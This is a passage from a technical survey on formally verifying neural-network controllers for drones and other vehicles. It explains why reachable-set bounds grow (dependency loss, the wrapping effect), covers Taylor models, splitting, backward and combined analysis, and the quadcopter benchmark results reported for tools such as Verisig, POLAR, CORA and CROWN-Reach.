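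This failure, called dependency loss, occurs when a calculation treats related quantities as independent. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* describes the same problem in earlier tools, which apply both extreme commands at every state, although hardly any real policy would do so.

### The wrapping effect

Sets can also grow because the tool has to fit each one into a simple shape. Suppose a drone drifts across the ground at a constant velocity while it slowly yaws. Because the model's axes turn with the drone, the set of possible forward and sideways velocities rotates. If this set starts as a square, with each velocity between −0.4 and 0.4 metres per second, it stands on one corner after the drone has yawed by 45 degrees. A tool that stores only boxes must enclose it in an upright box 1.41 times as wide, and the corners of that box contain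 velocities the drone cannot have.

After the next 45-degree turn, the tool rotates the enlarged box and draws a larger box around the result. After eight such turns, the drone has yawed through a full circle and the true set is the original square again, but the box is 16 times as wide and runs from −6.4 to 6.4 metres per second. Shorter steps make this worse. With one-degree steps, each box is only 1.7% wider than the one before, but after 360 steps the box is about 480 times as wide as the original.

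This growth is called the wrapping effect. It can occur even when the bound on the network is perfect and the tool keeps the relation between state and command within each control step. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, describes a method of this kind for models that jump from one control step to the next. The method bounds the policy and the motion as a single function from the current state to the next one, but then passes on only a lower and an upper limit for each variable. This would cause no problem in the distance example, which has one variable, but with twelve variables, every box discards any relations between them that the tool had computed.

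Iraky and Sogokon list zonotopes, along with boxes, among the shapes that suffer from wrapping, even though zonotopes can be rotated without loss when the drone yaws. The drone's nonlinear equations bend the set into a shape that a zonotope cannot represent exactly, so the tool adds new symbols to cover the difference. It also adds symbols for the network's error at every control step. Before the list gets too long, the tool must merge some of them by enclosing the set in a simpler shape.

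### Taylor-model flowpipes

A Taylor model, a polynomial plus a remainder interval, can address both problems because it describes the state as a function of where the flight began. Iraky and Sogokon write each piece of the flowpipe as P(x₀, t) + I, where x₀ is the starting state, t the time, P the polynomial and I the remainder. For the shrinking quantity y, with starting value y₀, a Taylor model of degree two in time is

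y₀(1 − t + t²/2) ± 0.0002.

At t = 0.1, the formula gives 0.905y₀ ± 0.0002, which runs from 0.814 to 0.905 and matches the true range to three decimal places. The guess-and-check bound was about a third wider. The formula also covers every moment of the step, since the tool can evaluate it at any t from 0 to 0.1.

Flow\*, a widely used tool for enclosing differential equations, builds flowpipes in this form. POLAR also expresses the network's commands as polynomials in x₀. In the distance example, the position after one control step is 0.5x₀ ± 0.05 and the next command is −0.5x₀ ± 0.15. Because both contain the same x₀, these terms partly cancel, and the next position is 0.25x₀ plus a remainder.

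Dependencies are still lost in the remainder, however. The policy reacts to the position, so the ±0.15 includes the position's ±0.05 uncertainty. Ordinary Taylor-model arithmetic treats the two as separate errors and gives 0.25x₀ ± 0.125, when ±0.075 would have been enough. After three control steps the total radius is 0.36 metres, a tenth of the range-only tool's 3.61 but larger than the correct 0.21. The remainder then grows by roughly half at each further step, and after ten steps the radius is 5.7 metres.

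There are two common remedies. A tool can give each remainder its own symbol, so that it cancels like x₀ does. POLAR's symbolic remainders apply the same idea inside the network. The tool can also absorb the remainder into the polynomial. Since x₀ runs from −1 to 1, 0.5x₀ ± 0.05 has the same range as 0.55x₀, so the tool can continue with 0.55x₀ and no remainder. Berz and Makino, who developed Taylor models for differential equations, introduced this second remedy, called shrink wrapping, and Iraky and Sogokon use it for long horizons. In the example, either remedy restores the correct radii of 0.55, 0.325 and 0.2125. With many variables, shrink wrapping may have to stretch a slanted, bent shape until it covers a box-shaped remainder, which loosens the bounds. Huang and colleagues warn that combining Taylor models often causes overestimation even with shrink wrapping.

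*CROWN-Reach*, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, combines Taylor models with CROWN's linear bounds, which is easiest if the network's upper and lower bounds have the same slope. If the command lies between −x − 0.1 and −x + 0.1, for example, the pair of bounds is the Taylor model −x ± 0.1. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) imposes equal slopes for this reason. It argues that carrying a linear Taylor model through the network layer by layer gives loose bounds, because each layer is approximated without regard to the ones that follow, and that higher-degree models take too much computation. CROWN works backwards from the output, so it takes the later layers into account. However, it still approximates the command as a linear function of the state. If the policy is strongly nonlinear within the current set of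 states, the remainder will be large, and the only remedy is to make the set smaller.

### Splitting and its cost

Every method in this section works better on small sets, because any smooth function is nearly a straight line over a short enough range. If a proof fails, the user can cut the starting set into pieces, verify each piece separately and combine the results. Many processors can share this work by checking different pieces.

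Splitting helps even the range-only tool in the distance example. If it cuts the starting range into 16 equal pieces, the possible positions after three control steps have a radius of 0.57 metres, down from 3.61. But no number of pieces would bring the radius below 0.36 metres, because the policy's uncertainty of 0.1 is added again at every control step, after the splitting, and the tool amplifies it each time. After ten control steps, this minimum would be 5.7 metres. Splitting reduces the initial error but not how fast it grows, so it is most useful for short flights.

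*Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* measured the gain for a vehicle moving along a line, whose state is its position and velocity. The error is the fraction by which the area of the computed set exceeds that of the smallest box around simulated states.

| Method | Computing time | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds, one piece | 0.63 s | 848 |
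| Linear bounds, 16 pieces | 9.87 s | 19.87 |
| Semidefinite bounds, one piece | 20.31 s | 206 |
| Semidefinite bounds, 16 pieces | 347.14 s | 19.35 |

Splitting the starting set into 16 pieces took about 16 times as long and cut the error by a factor of 43. The less precise method with splitting also gave a smaller error than the more precise method without it, in half the time. When both methods split the starting set, their errors were nearly the same. It seems better to use computing time on more pieces than on tighter bounds for each piece, at least with two variables.

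Splitting the starting set becomes impractical with more variables. Sixteen pieces in two variables means four along each. Four along each of the six variables that differ in the benchmark's starting set would make 4,096 pieces, which would take 43 minutes at 0.63 seconds each. If all twelve variables varied, there would be 16.8 million pieces and the calculation would take four months on one processor. Each piece would also take longer for a quadcopter than for a vehicle on a line. Even small starting sets can need splitting. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) reports that the developers of the tool Verisig had to use 16 pieces for a simplified quadcopter starting within a square ten centimetres wide, and each piece took between 10 and 59 minutes.

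Tools can save work by splitting only where the bounds are too loose. CROWN-Reach refines its reachable sets this way, using branch and bound. It also samples flights to look for counterexamples, because splitting cannot prove a false property. Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits too. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) tested bounds that use the network's curvature as well as its slope, on a six-variable quadcopter model whose policy has two layers of 32 neurons. These bounds needed substantially fewer pieces to reach a given precision, and their advantage was greatest on small pieces, where a curve fits the network almost exactly. Both approaches delay the exponential growth in the number of pieces but do not remove it.

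### Collisions between control steps

Schilling and colleagues illustrate why it is dangerous to check safety only at the control steps. Their quadcopter must follow a bent path and stay inside a safety corridor around it. Its policy is a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in one of eight commands. The policy issues a command every 0.2 seconds, 30 times in all. In their illustration, the drone is inside the corridor at every control step but briefly leaves it between two of them.

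Their model has six variables, three for position and three for velocity, and the policy sets the tilt directly, so the acceleration is constant during a control step. For an acceleration a and a control step of h seconds, the path bulges away from the straight line between two checks by at most ah²/8. At a tilt of 30 degrees, the sideways acceleration in this model is 9.81 × tan 30°, or 5.7 metres per second squared, which allows a bulge of 2.8 centimetres over 0.2 seconds. A safety margin of that size would make checks at the control steps sufficient in a straight stretch of corridor, but not near a thin wall, which the drone could pass through between two checks.

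Taylor models deal with both cases without a special margin. Schilling and colleagues evaluate each one twice. Inserting the whole time interval gives a set that covers the entire control step, which they compare with the unsafe states, and inserting only the final moment gives a smaller set, from which the next control step begins. In this way they proved that the quadcopter reaches the end of the corridor without ever leaving it. (Decision trees bring a different difficulty: two almost identical states can lead to opposite commands, so the tool has to cut the set wherever it straddles one of the tree's questions.)

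### Working backwards from the obstacle

Forward analysis is particularly difficult when an obstacle lies straight ahead. Suppose the policy steers some flights to the left of a pillar and others to the right. A neural network with continuous activation functions gives nearly equal commands in nearly equal states, so the possible positions cannot split into two separate groups. Unless some flights hit the pillar, the positions form a single horseshoe around it. Boxes and zonotopes are convex, meaning they contain the straight line between any two of their points, so any one of them that encloses the horseshoe also covers the pillar, and the proof fails even if every flight is safe.

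*Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and How, 2022) avoids this by working backward from the obstacle. It computes the states from which the policy would steer the vehicle into the obstacle one control step later, then the states that lead to those, and so on back to the start of the flight. If none of these sets overlaps the starting set, the flight is safe. If the policy always avoids the obstacle, no state outside the obstacle leads into it, so a sufficiently precise calculation can stop after one step instead of covering the whole flight.

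Running a network backwards is harder than running it forwards. A ReLU neuron outputs 0 for every negative input, so the input can't be recovered from an output of 0. A layer's weights may also map many inputs to the same output. Rober and colleagues avoid inverting the network. They first ignore the policy and find all states from which some permitted command could lead to the obstacle. They then use CROWN to bound the network forwards over that region. Finally, they discard the states from which no command within CROWN's bounds leads to the obstacle.

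The distance example shows why the last step matters. If an obstacle lies between −2 and −1.5 and commands are limited to between −5 and 5, some permitted command takes the drone into the obstacle in one step from any position between −4.5 and 1, which includes the whole starting range from −1 to 1. But the policy's actual commands are within 0.1 of −x, so the drone can hit the obstacle in one step only from positions between −4.1 and −2.9. These positions are well clear of the starting range, and each further step back in time moves them further away, because the policy moves the drone towards the goal and tracing its motion backwards leads away from the goal.

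Rober and colleagues tested the method on a simplified ground robot with an obstacle in its path and proved that the robot was safe, which two forward tools had failed to do. The robot's model is linear and the theory covers only linear models, so it doesn't apply to a realistic quadcopter. A further refinement reduced the overestimation by up to 88%.

Splitting also helps here, but how much depends on what the tool splits. Rober, Everett and colleagues (2022), in *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops*, found that splitting the region in which they bound the network could not reduce the error below a certain level, because the finer bounds apply only to the current step and the calculation still uses coarse bounds for the steps between it and the obstacle. Splitting the obstacle itself keeps all the sets small from the start. Splitting both reduced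 the error nearly tenfold for the same computing time.

### FABRIC: meeting in the middle

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) extends backward analysis to nonlinear motion and combines it with forward analysis. The forward analysis covers at least the first three quarters of the flight and the backward analysis covers the rest, so errors have less time to build up in each.

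The tool must combine the forward and backward computations differently for obstacles and for goals. To prove that the drone avoids the unsafe set, it computes every state from which a collision may follow in the remaining steps under at least one allowed disturbance. This set may include extra states but must not miss any dangerous ones. The proof succeeds if no forward set touches the unsafe set and the last forward set contains none of these dangerous states. To prove arrival, the tool needs a set of states from which the drone must reach the goal whatever the disturbance. This set may leave out some states that qualify but must not include any that don't, and the last forward set has to fit inside it.

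To bound the dangerous states, Akinwande and colleagues enclose the equations of motion between flat-sided bounds and give these to a mixed-integer solver along with the network. The bounds are loose at first because they must hold over the vehicle's whole operating region. The solver returns a smaller box, so the tool recomputes the bounds over that box and solves again, for up to ten rounds. On the hardest test problem, this took less time than an earlier method and produced a set with less than 1/2,900 of the volume.

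Sets of states from which the drone is guaranteed to reach the goal are harder to compute. The most successful method samples many states, keeps those that reach the goal, and fits the largest possible box among them. Because the samples don't prove that every state in the box reaches the goal, the method then runs a forward analysis from the whole box. If any part of the computed result lies outside the goal, it has to try a smaller box.

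Akinwande and colleagues tested FABRIC on three problems adapted from ARCH-COMP: a cart with a moving part (TORA), a car that steers like a unicycle, and an aircraft that controls its attitude. Each problem had a small, a medium and a large policy. The table shows the computing times for the medium policies, which are the same size as those in the competition.

| Problem | State variables | Control steps, forward + backward | Forward analysis only | FABRIC, arrival | FABRIC, avoidance |
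|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 4 | 15 + 5 | 2.2 s | 10.1 s | 6.6 s |
| Car | 4 | 47 + 3 | 1,158 s | 261 s | 260 s |
| Aircraft attitude | 6 | 8 + 2 | 5,823 s | 7,350 s | 3,459 s |

A single forward run proves both arrival and avoidance, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each, so its two times should be added for a fair comparison. In total time, FABRIC was 2.2 times faster than forward analysis for the car, and 3.7 times faster with the largest policy, which had 1,000 neurons. It was slower for the cart problem, which forward analysis solves in seconds, and took nearly twice as long for the aircraft.

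The gain for the car came from replacing only three of the 50 control steps with backward steps. To limit wrapping, the tool gives the solver up to ten control steps as one large problem instead of drawing a box after each step. The three backward steps shortened the last of these problems from ten control steps to seven. This probably explains most of the saving, because each additional step makes such a problem much harder.

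The aircraft is the closest of the three problems to a quadcopter, but its six variables describe only its orientation and rotation, and its flight lasts one second. FABRIC proved avoidance 1.7 times faster there and was slower overall only because of the proof of arrival. In a separate test, FABRIC took about an hour and a half to find a box of states from which the aircraft must reach the goal in five steps. The box had about 0.0007 times the volume of the goal, which corresponds to roughly 30% of the goal's width in each variable. A forward set has to fit inside a box like this, and a quadcopter's twelve variables would make the search even harder. Backward analysis therefore looks more promising for proving that a quadcopter avoids obstacles than for proving that it reaches its goal.

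Like Rober's methods and the α,β-CROWN tutorial, FABRIC also has the limitation that its model jumps from one control step to the next. The state changes by its current rate multiplied by the length of the control step, as if the drone flew in a straight line in between. The resulting proof doesn't rule out collisions between control steps, and even at the control steps the modeled motion differs slightly from the one given by the differential equations. Users could allow for both problems by adding a disturbance large enough to cover the difference and enlarging the obstacles, but each change would make the sets bigger and the proof harder to complete.

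## What has been proved about learned quadcopter controllers so far?

An early 2018 proof about a learned quadcopter policy used a model with six state variables and a plan that led the drone around obstacles. Several tools have since verified a policy on a more realistic model with all twelve state variables, but in a task without obstacles.

### Following a plan past obstacles

*Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) divided the problem between a path planner and a verification tool. The planner draws a path of straight segments to the goal that keeps a margin from every obstacle. A point moves along this path at known speeds, and the policy's task is to keep the drone close to it. The tool proves that the drone never strays from the point by more than the margin, so the drone touches no obstacle and is near the goal when the point arrives there. The proof does not depend on where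 the obstacles are, because it uses only the difference between the drone's position and the point's.

The drone's six variables are its position and velocity along three axes. The policy sets the pitch angle θ, the roll angle φ and the thrust per unit of mass τ, and the velocities follow

v̇ₓ = g tan θ, v̇ᵧ = −g tan φ, v̇_z = τ − g.

These equations leave out the time a real drone takes to tilt. Each angle is either −0.1 or 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees), and the thrust is either 7.81 or 11.81 metres per second squared, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible commands. None of them makes the drone hover, because each accelerates it at about 1 metre per second squared along each horizontal axis and at 2 up or down. The drone stays near the plan by switching between commands. Control engineers call this "bang-bang" control, and for a model of this kind it is the best way to follow a plan made of straight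 segments.

Ivanov and colleagues verified a policy that has two hidden layers of 20 tanh neurons and imitates a model-predictive controller. An earlier method for such policies simulated the drone following the hardest plan. The largest deviation in that simulation bounds the deviation for every other plan of the same length, but only if the drone starts from the exact state that was simulated. Ivanov and colleagues instead fixed one plan and used a verification tool to prove a bound for a set of starting states. If the drone starts anywhere in a square ten centimetres wide around the beginning of the plan, at the plan's altitude and with no velocity relative to it, then it stays within 0.32 metres of the plan along each axis for 30 control steps.

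The bound applies to each axis separately, so the drone could be 0.32 metres off along both horizontal axes at once, or 0.45 metres from the plan in a straight line. A plan that passes a round pillar therefore needs a margin of up to 0.45 metres, plus an allowance for the drone's body. The goal region must also contain every position within 0.32 metres of the plan's end along each axis.

Wang and colleagues, who used this task to test POLAR-Express, give a full plan, which moves at 0.25 metres per second along one or both horizontal axes and changes direction after two, four and five seconds. The flight lasts six seconds and covers about two metres, so the permitted deviation is large compared with the distance flown. Much of this deviation is unavoidable, because the plan reverses its motion along one axis at each of the three corners, and the drone has to change its velocity along that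 axis by 0.5 metres per second. With an acceleration of 0.98 metres per second squared, this takes half a second, and even a drone that reacted at once would overshoot by 13 centimetres.

### Turning the network into a moving system

In 2018 there were already good tools for enclosing the motion of systems described by differential equations, but they could not process neural networks. Verisig makes the network look like such a system. For a tanh neuron with input z, it introduces an artificial time s that runs from 0 to 1, and defines h(s) = tanh(sz). This quantity starts at 0 and changes at the rate

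dh/ds = z(1 − h²).

When s reaches 1, h equals tanh(z), the neuron's output. If z = 1, for example, h starts rising at a rate of 1, slows as it grows, and ends at 0.76. A sigmoid neuron works nearly the same way, but h starts at 0.5 and changes at the rate zh(1 − h).

All the neurons in a layer run through this artificial time together while the drone stays where it is. Their final values determine the inputs of the next layer. After the last layer, real time resumes and the drone moves for one control step. Flow\* can treat the network and the drone as a single system that switches between several sets of equations, and enclose the whole sequence with Taylor models.

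The method needs two extra variables for each neuron in a layer, one for its input and one for its changing output. A layer of 20 neurons therefore adds 40 variables to the drone's six. Computing time grows linearly with the number of layers. Ivanov and colleagues tested this by bounding the outputs of networks with two to ten layers, trained to drive an underpowered car up a hill, using both Verisig and a mixed-integer solver. The solver was faster for small networks, but its computing time grew exponentially with depth.

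This approach works for sigmoid and tanh neurons because the derivative of each function is a simple polynomial in the function's own value. ReLU has a corner, so no smooth equation of this kind can describe it. Later tools mostly skip the conversion and compute bounds for each layer directly, which avoids the extra variables.

### Why eight commands are harder than a continuous range

Most of the computing time in the quadcopter proof came from the policy's choice among eight commands. The network is a classifier that picks one command for each state. The policy tilts the drone left on one side of a boundary in the state space and right on the other, so a set of states that lies across the boundary splits in two. If the drone starts from rest, the two tilts lead to velocities that differ by 0.39 metres per second after one 0.2-second control step, and to positions four centimetres apart.

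Verisig follows each group of states separately, because a single set enclosing both would also contain all the states in between, which no flight reaches. Each group may later cross another boundary and split again. If two commands were possible at each of the 30 control steps, there would be about a billion sequences to check, and if all eight were possible, about 10²⁷. The proof finished, so most sets must allow fewer choices than that. Loose bounds on the network add more sequences, because the tool must also follow any command it cannot rule out, even if the policy would never give it.

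A policy with continuous outputs avoids this difficulty. Its commands change gradually with the state, so a single Taylor model can represent all of them.

Ivanov and colleagues divided the starting set into sixteen equal squares, and verifying them took a total of 27,036 seconds, or seven and a half hours. The slowest square took five and a half times as long as the fastest, probably because the tool had to follow more branches from it. Ivanov and colleagues suggested that a tool could save time by detecting when a branch enters states it has already verified, since the drone's future depends only on its current state.

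### Faster tools and reusable proofs

Wang and colleagues repeated the proof for one of the sixteen squares with newer tools. The table compares their times with the original result for the same square. The 2018 run used a different computer.

| Tool | Verdict | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Verisig (2018) | verified | 1,837 s |
| Verisig 2.0 | verified | 961 s |
| POLAR-Express | verified | 13.1 s |
| α,β-CROWN with Flow\* | unknown | 10,854 s |

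At 13 seconds per square, POLAR-Express would need about three and a half minutes for the whole starting set. α,β-CROWN combined with Flow\* ran for three hours without a conclusive result. It kept only the range of the network's outputs, which makes the sets larger and more likely to cross a boundary between two commands. The other four tools in the study could not be used because they could not represent a policy that switches between separate commands.

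All these runs cover a single plan. A longer or different route would normally need a new proof, but much of the work can be reused. The equations for the difference between drone and plan contain the plan's velocity but not its position. If the policy also takes only this difference as input, a proof for a segment flown north at 0.25 metres per second holds for every other segment with the same velocity and duration, wherever it is. SceneChecker, a tool for vehicles that follow plans with many segments, reuses computed sets across similar segments for this reason.

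Reuse is valid only if the drone enters the new segment in a state that the old proof covered. Verisig's result does not guarantee this, because its starting set allows a deviation of only five centimetres and no relative velocity, while the proved bound allows 32 centimetres at any time in the flight. Chaining segments requires a larger starting set to which the drone always returns by the end of the segment. Such a set is easier to find if the policy corrects its errors quickly.

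Hu and colleagues tested Reach-SDP on a six-variable quadcopter. The quadcopter's policy has continuous commands, so the calculation did not branch, but the task is much simpler than the twelve-variable benchmark.

### The twelve-variable benchmark

ARCH-COMP's quadcopter benchmark, which the competition calls QUAD, includes the tilting and turning that the six-variable models leave out. From a level start, with every position and velocity within 0.4 of zero, the drone has five seconds to bring its altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 metres and keep it there. Depending on where it starts, it has to climb between 0.6 and 1.4 metres to the middle of this range. (The competition report prints "attitude" where it states the goal, but the variable x₃ is the altitude.)

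Huang and colleagues trained a policy for this task and verified it with POLAR in 1,271 seconds on one processor core. They count a task as verified if the computed set for the last control step lies entirely inside the goal. Their proof therefore shows that the drone is at the goal altitude at the end of the five seconds, but not that it stays there.

Other tools of the time did not get nearly as far. Verisig 2.0 took more than five hours to analyze the first three control steps. At the fourth, its error bound for the policy's commands reached 10¹⁵, too large for any further calculation to be useful. NNV ran out of memory during the first step.

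The size of the starting set strongly affected POLAR's results. Huang and colleagues repeated the calculation for four sizes with the same policy. The table shows the runs that used degree-four polynomials and all of POLAR's techniques. The remainder is the part of the bound on the final altitude that the polynomial does not include.

| Starting range of each position and velocity | Width of altitude remainder after 5 s | Time |
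|---|---|---|
| −0.05 to 0.05 | 0.00006 m | 270 s |
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.0002 m | 304 s |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | 0.0008 m | 396 s |
| −0.4 to 0.4 | 0.037 m | 1,271 s |

Each doubling of the range up to 0.2 made the remainder three to four times as wide, but the last doubling made it 46 times as wide. At that point the remainder took up almost a third of the goal's 0.12-metre width, and the true spread of altitudes had to fit in the rest. The benchmark's starting set therefore seems close to the largest that POLAR could verify without splitting it.

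Even so, a single large calculation took much less computing time than splitting the starting set would have. The largest starting set is eight times as wide as the smallest in each of six variables, so filling it would take 8⁶ = 262,144 of the smallest sets. At 270 seconds each, they would need more than two years on one core, compared with 21 minutes for the whole set at once.

The largest starting set also needed every technique that POLAR offers. With polynomials of degree three, the calculation failed before the fiftieth step. It also failed without symbolic remainders, which let errors cancel inside the network, or without Bernstein polynomials. For each activation function, POLAR computes both a Taylor and a Bernstein approximation and keeps whichever leads to the smaller remainder. It used the Bernstein version for only 3.25% of the 9,600 neuron calculations in the flight, but the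 proof depended on those cases, presumably because one badly approximated neuron enlarges the set for every later step.

For this drone, at least, a wider range of starting states is a greater obstacle to verification than a bigger network. With the smallest starting set, Huang and colleagues tried policies of two to five layers with 64 to 200 neurons per layer, and POLAR verified all of them. The largest had 1,000 neurons, about five times as many as the benchmark's policy.

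### Tool results from 2023 to 2026

POLAR-Express took 1,007 seconds on QUAD with a single thread and 529 seconds with twelve. Of those 529 seconds, it spent 317 on the network and the rest on the drone's motion, so a faster method for bounding networks could reduce the total by at most about 60%.

Wang and colleagues ran six other tools on the same benchmark, and none produced a valid proof. JuliaReach came closest, but its sets grew out of control after 25 of the 50 steps. CORA completed a calculation in 2,219 seconds, but its sets did not contain some simulated flights, so they could not support a proof. Such an error is more serious than an "unknown" verdict because the output looks like a normal result unless someone compares it with simulations.

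CORA has since returned "verified" for QUAD in the competition, taking 30 seconds in 2025 (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*) and 33 seconds in 2026 (Sasaki and colleagues). POLAR, POLAR-Express and CROWN-Reach, which represent sets in a different way, also verified that the drone reaches its altitude, so the result does not depend on CORA alone. The table lists the results. The competition ran its tools on a server with a 64-core processor, while POLAR and POLAR-Express ran on a six-core computer.

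| Tool | Starting range | Verdict | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR | −0.4 to 0.4 | verified | 1,271 s |
| POLAR-Express (2023) | −0.4 to 0.4 | verified | 529 s |
| CORA (2026) | −0.4 to 0.4 | verified | 33 s |
| CROWN-Reach (2026) | −0.4 to 0.4, in 1,024 pieces | verified | 3,466 s |
| JuliaReach (2026) | −0.4 to 0.4 | unknown | |
| JuliaReach (2026) | −0.004 to 0.004 | verified | 10 s |

CROWN-Reach took about a hundred times as long as CORA, mainly because it had to verify 1,024 pieces. It split each of the three position ranges into eight parts and the forward velocity range into two, because its linear bounds for the network need smaller sets than CORA's polynomial zonotopes do.

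CROWN-Reach had to split the drone's north and east positions because the policy receives all twelve variables as inputs, so its commands can depend on where the drone is. Position affects the motion only through these commands, and does not appear on the right-hand side of the twelve equations, since the laws of motion are the same everywhere. Splitting north and east into eight parts each multiplied the number of pieces by 64. A policy without these two inputs could hold the drone's altitude just as well, and verifying it would probably take far fewer pieces.

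JuliaReach could verify only a tiny part of the starting set, with one hundredth of the full range in each of six variables, or 10⁻¹² of the volume. The proof covers a drone that starts within four millimetres of the centre along each axis, moving at no more than four millimetres per second along each. Covering the full set with pieces of this size would take a trillion ten-second runs, or about 300,000 years on one machine, though larger pieces might work in some regions. JuliaReach used polynomials of degree one in the starting state for this benchmark, whereas POLAR needed degree four for the full set, which may partly explain the difference.

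Simulated flights suggest that the policy also works from the rest of the starting set, and the other tools have proved it. JuliaReach therefore returned "unknown" only because of its own limitations.

The results for QUAD hardly changed between 2025 and 2026. CORA and CROWN-Reach verified it in both years, and each took almost the same time as before. JuliaReach failed on the full starting set in 2025 and again in 2026, after its developers had rewritten its Taylor-model software and made several proofs two to three times faster. NNV also failed in 2025 and did not take part in 2026, and immrax reported no result for QUAD in either year. Sasaki and colleagues describe the verdicts across all the benchmarks as essentially unchanged.

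The field may still be progressing. The competition used the same twelve benchmarks in both years, so a tool that had already verified QUAD could improve on it only by verifying it faster. Sasaki and colleagues call for harder benchmarks with larger networks, more complex motion and more demanding requirements.

### Arrival and avoidance on the same drone

A harder quadcopter benchmark could start by adding an obstacle, since QUAD has none. QUAD's requirement concerns only altitude, so a flight that reached one metre would pass even if the drone drifted far enough sideways to hit a wall. The drone may start with a sideways velocity of 0.4 metres per second, which could carry it two metres in five seconds if the policy did not counteract it.

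The existing calculations may already contain much of what a proof of collision avoidance would need. To bound the altitude, a tool has to enclose all twelve variables, including horizontal position, at every moment of the flight. A user could check whether this enclosure, called a flowpipe, overlaps a wall or pillar. If it never does, the run that proved the drone reaches its goal also proves that it avoids that obstacle, with almost no extra computation. The published verdicts are not enough to determine how close an obstacle could be, because a flowpipe can be narrow in altitude but wide in horizontal position.

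Another ARCH-COMP benchmark, the attitude-control task that Akinwande and colleagues adapted for FABRIC, has an unsafe set but no goal. Its policy has three layers of 64 neurons, like QUAD's, and must keep a rotating body out of a specified combination of orientations and rotation rates for three seconds. Each variable starts within a range only 0.01 wide. In 2026 CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each verified the policy in three to seven seconds. The competition's table lists the same task as "falsified" for immrax, which does not hold commands constant between control steps, so whether a policy counts as safe can depend on timing alone.

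Proofs of both arrival and avoidance exist for simpler quadcopters. Verisig's result covers both for a neural-network policy, but the tool proved only a limit on how far the drone can deviate from its plan. Arrival and avoidance then follow from the shape of the plan, so an error in the margin around an obstacle would invalidate the conclusion even if the tool made no mistake. In Schilling and colleagues' proof for a decision-tree policy, the tool checked both the safety corridor and the arrival. Several tools have also proved both requirements for a ground robot with four variables that drives around a square obstacle.

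Avoiding obstacles is easier in the six-variable model used in these quadcopter proofs, because the policy can change the drone's tilt instantly. In the twelve-variable model, the drone keeps moving towards the obstacle while it tilts, so a margin that is large enough in the six-variable model may be too small.

A possible next step is to combine the two lines of work and prove a limit on how far a twelve-variable drone strays from a plan. Given the difficulties with both tasks, a policy with continuous commands would be a better choice than one with eight commands. The starting set would also have to include the tilts and rotation rates a drone has when it enters a new segment, six variables that QUAD fixes at zero. If each had its own range, even halving every range would multiply the number of pieces by 64. Certificate functions are another option, since they can prove safety without following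 the flight step by step.

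## Can a policy be trained so that it is easier to verify?

The tools described so far are designed to bound what a finished policy does. Engineers can also train the policy so that these bounds are tighter. For a ground robot with four state variables, this cut one tool's computing time from 412 seconds to 2.3 seconds. For a twelve-variable quadcopter that has to pass obstacles, a similar effort produced a proof that covers only 0.3 seconds of flight.

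### Why equally good policies can differ

A verification tool bounds the calculation inside the network, so two networks that issue exactly the same commands can get very different bounds. Take the drone on a line from the earlier example, whose distance from the goal changes from x to x + 0.5u in each control step. Compare the policy u = −x with

u = −x + w(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x).

The bracket is zero for every x, so both policies halve the distance at each step. But if x lies between −r and r, zonotopes can only bound the bracket between −r/2 and r/2. With w = 2, the computed radius after one step is 0.5r + 0.5r = r, so the radius never shrinks. With w = 3, it grows by a quarter at each step and is 9.3 times its initial value after ten steps, while the true radius has fallen to about a thousandth of its initial value. Ordinary training scores only the flights, which are identical, so it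 does not favour the network with w = 0.

A policy that responds steeply to changes in state has wider bounds, even when no terms cancel inside the network. A Taylor model's error grows quickly with the range of a neuron's input, and tripling the neuron's incoming weights widens that range as much as tripling the width of the set of states does.

Some tasks need a controller whose output changes sharply with its input. In *Verification in the Loop*, Wang and colleagues tried to train a network for a car that closes in on a slower vehicle and must first brake, then speed up again to match it. Over 75 control steps the bounds became so loose that small changes to the weights could leave the computed set unchanged, and the training failed. They solved the problem by using a network for the first six steps and a linear policy after that. Ordinary reinforcement learning had produced a network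 with ten hidden neurons that was safe in 99.8% of 500 simulated drives on the same task, but its computed reachable set grew too large after about ten steps, so the verification result was "unknown".

### Putting the reachable set into the loss

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a number called the loss. If the loss depends on the computed reachable set, training favours policies whose sets are small, away from the unsafe states and near the goal. Wang and colleagues did this using only the verifier's output. They shifted the weights slightly in one direction and then in the opposite one, computed the reachable set for both versions, and moved the weights towards the version whose set was further from the unsafe states and closer to the goal.

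About 60 such updates were enough for the car, using a linear policy with two adjustable numbers, and for an oscillator, using a network with two hidden neurons. Each update for the oscillator took about 86 seconds with loose bounds and 115 with tighter ones. The tighter bounds reduced the number of updates from 55 to 40, so training took a little under 80 minutes either way.

This method is unlikely to work for a large network, because one shift of thousands of weights reveals little about the effect of each. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, instead compute the reachable set with CROWN. Its operations are differentiable, so a single backward pass shows how every weight affects the set. In each round of training, they compute a box of possible states for every control step, work out the loss from these boxes, and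 adjust the weights. The core of the loss is

w₁ Σ ‖cₜ − g‖ + w₂ Σ Vₜ,

where cₜ is the centre of the box at step t, Vₜ its volume and g the centre of the goal. Further terms penalise overlap with obstacles and reward overlap with the goal. The method needs no simulated flights and no score for them.

Chaudhury and colleagues tested the volume term on a wheeled robot that sets its speed and turning rate directly. A policy trained with w₂ = 4 drove almost identically to one trained with w₂ = 0.05, but its boxes were much smaller. In another test, the robot had to pass two obstacles. Sampled runs of a linear policy avoided both, but the policy's boxes overlapped one. The boxes of a network with three hidden layers cleared both obstacles for all 24 steps. The simplest policy is therefore not always the easiest to verify. The network's extra freedom probably let training find a route with tighter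 bounds.

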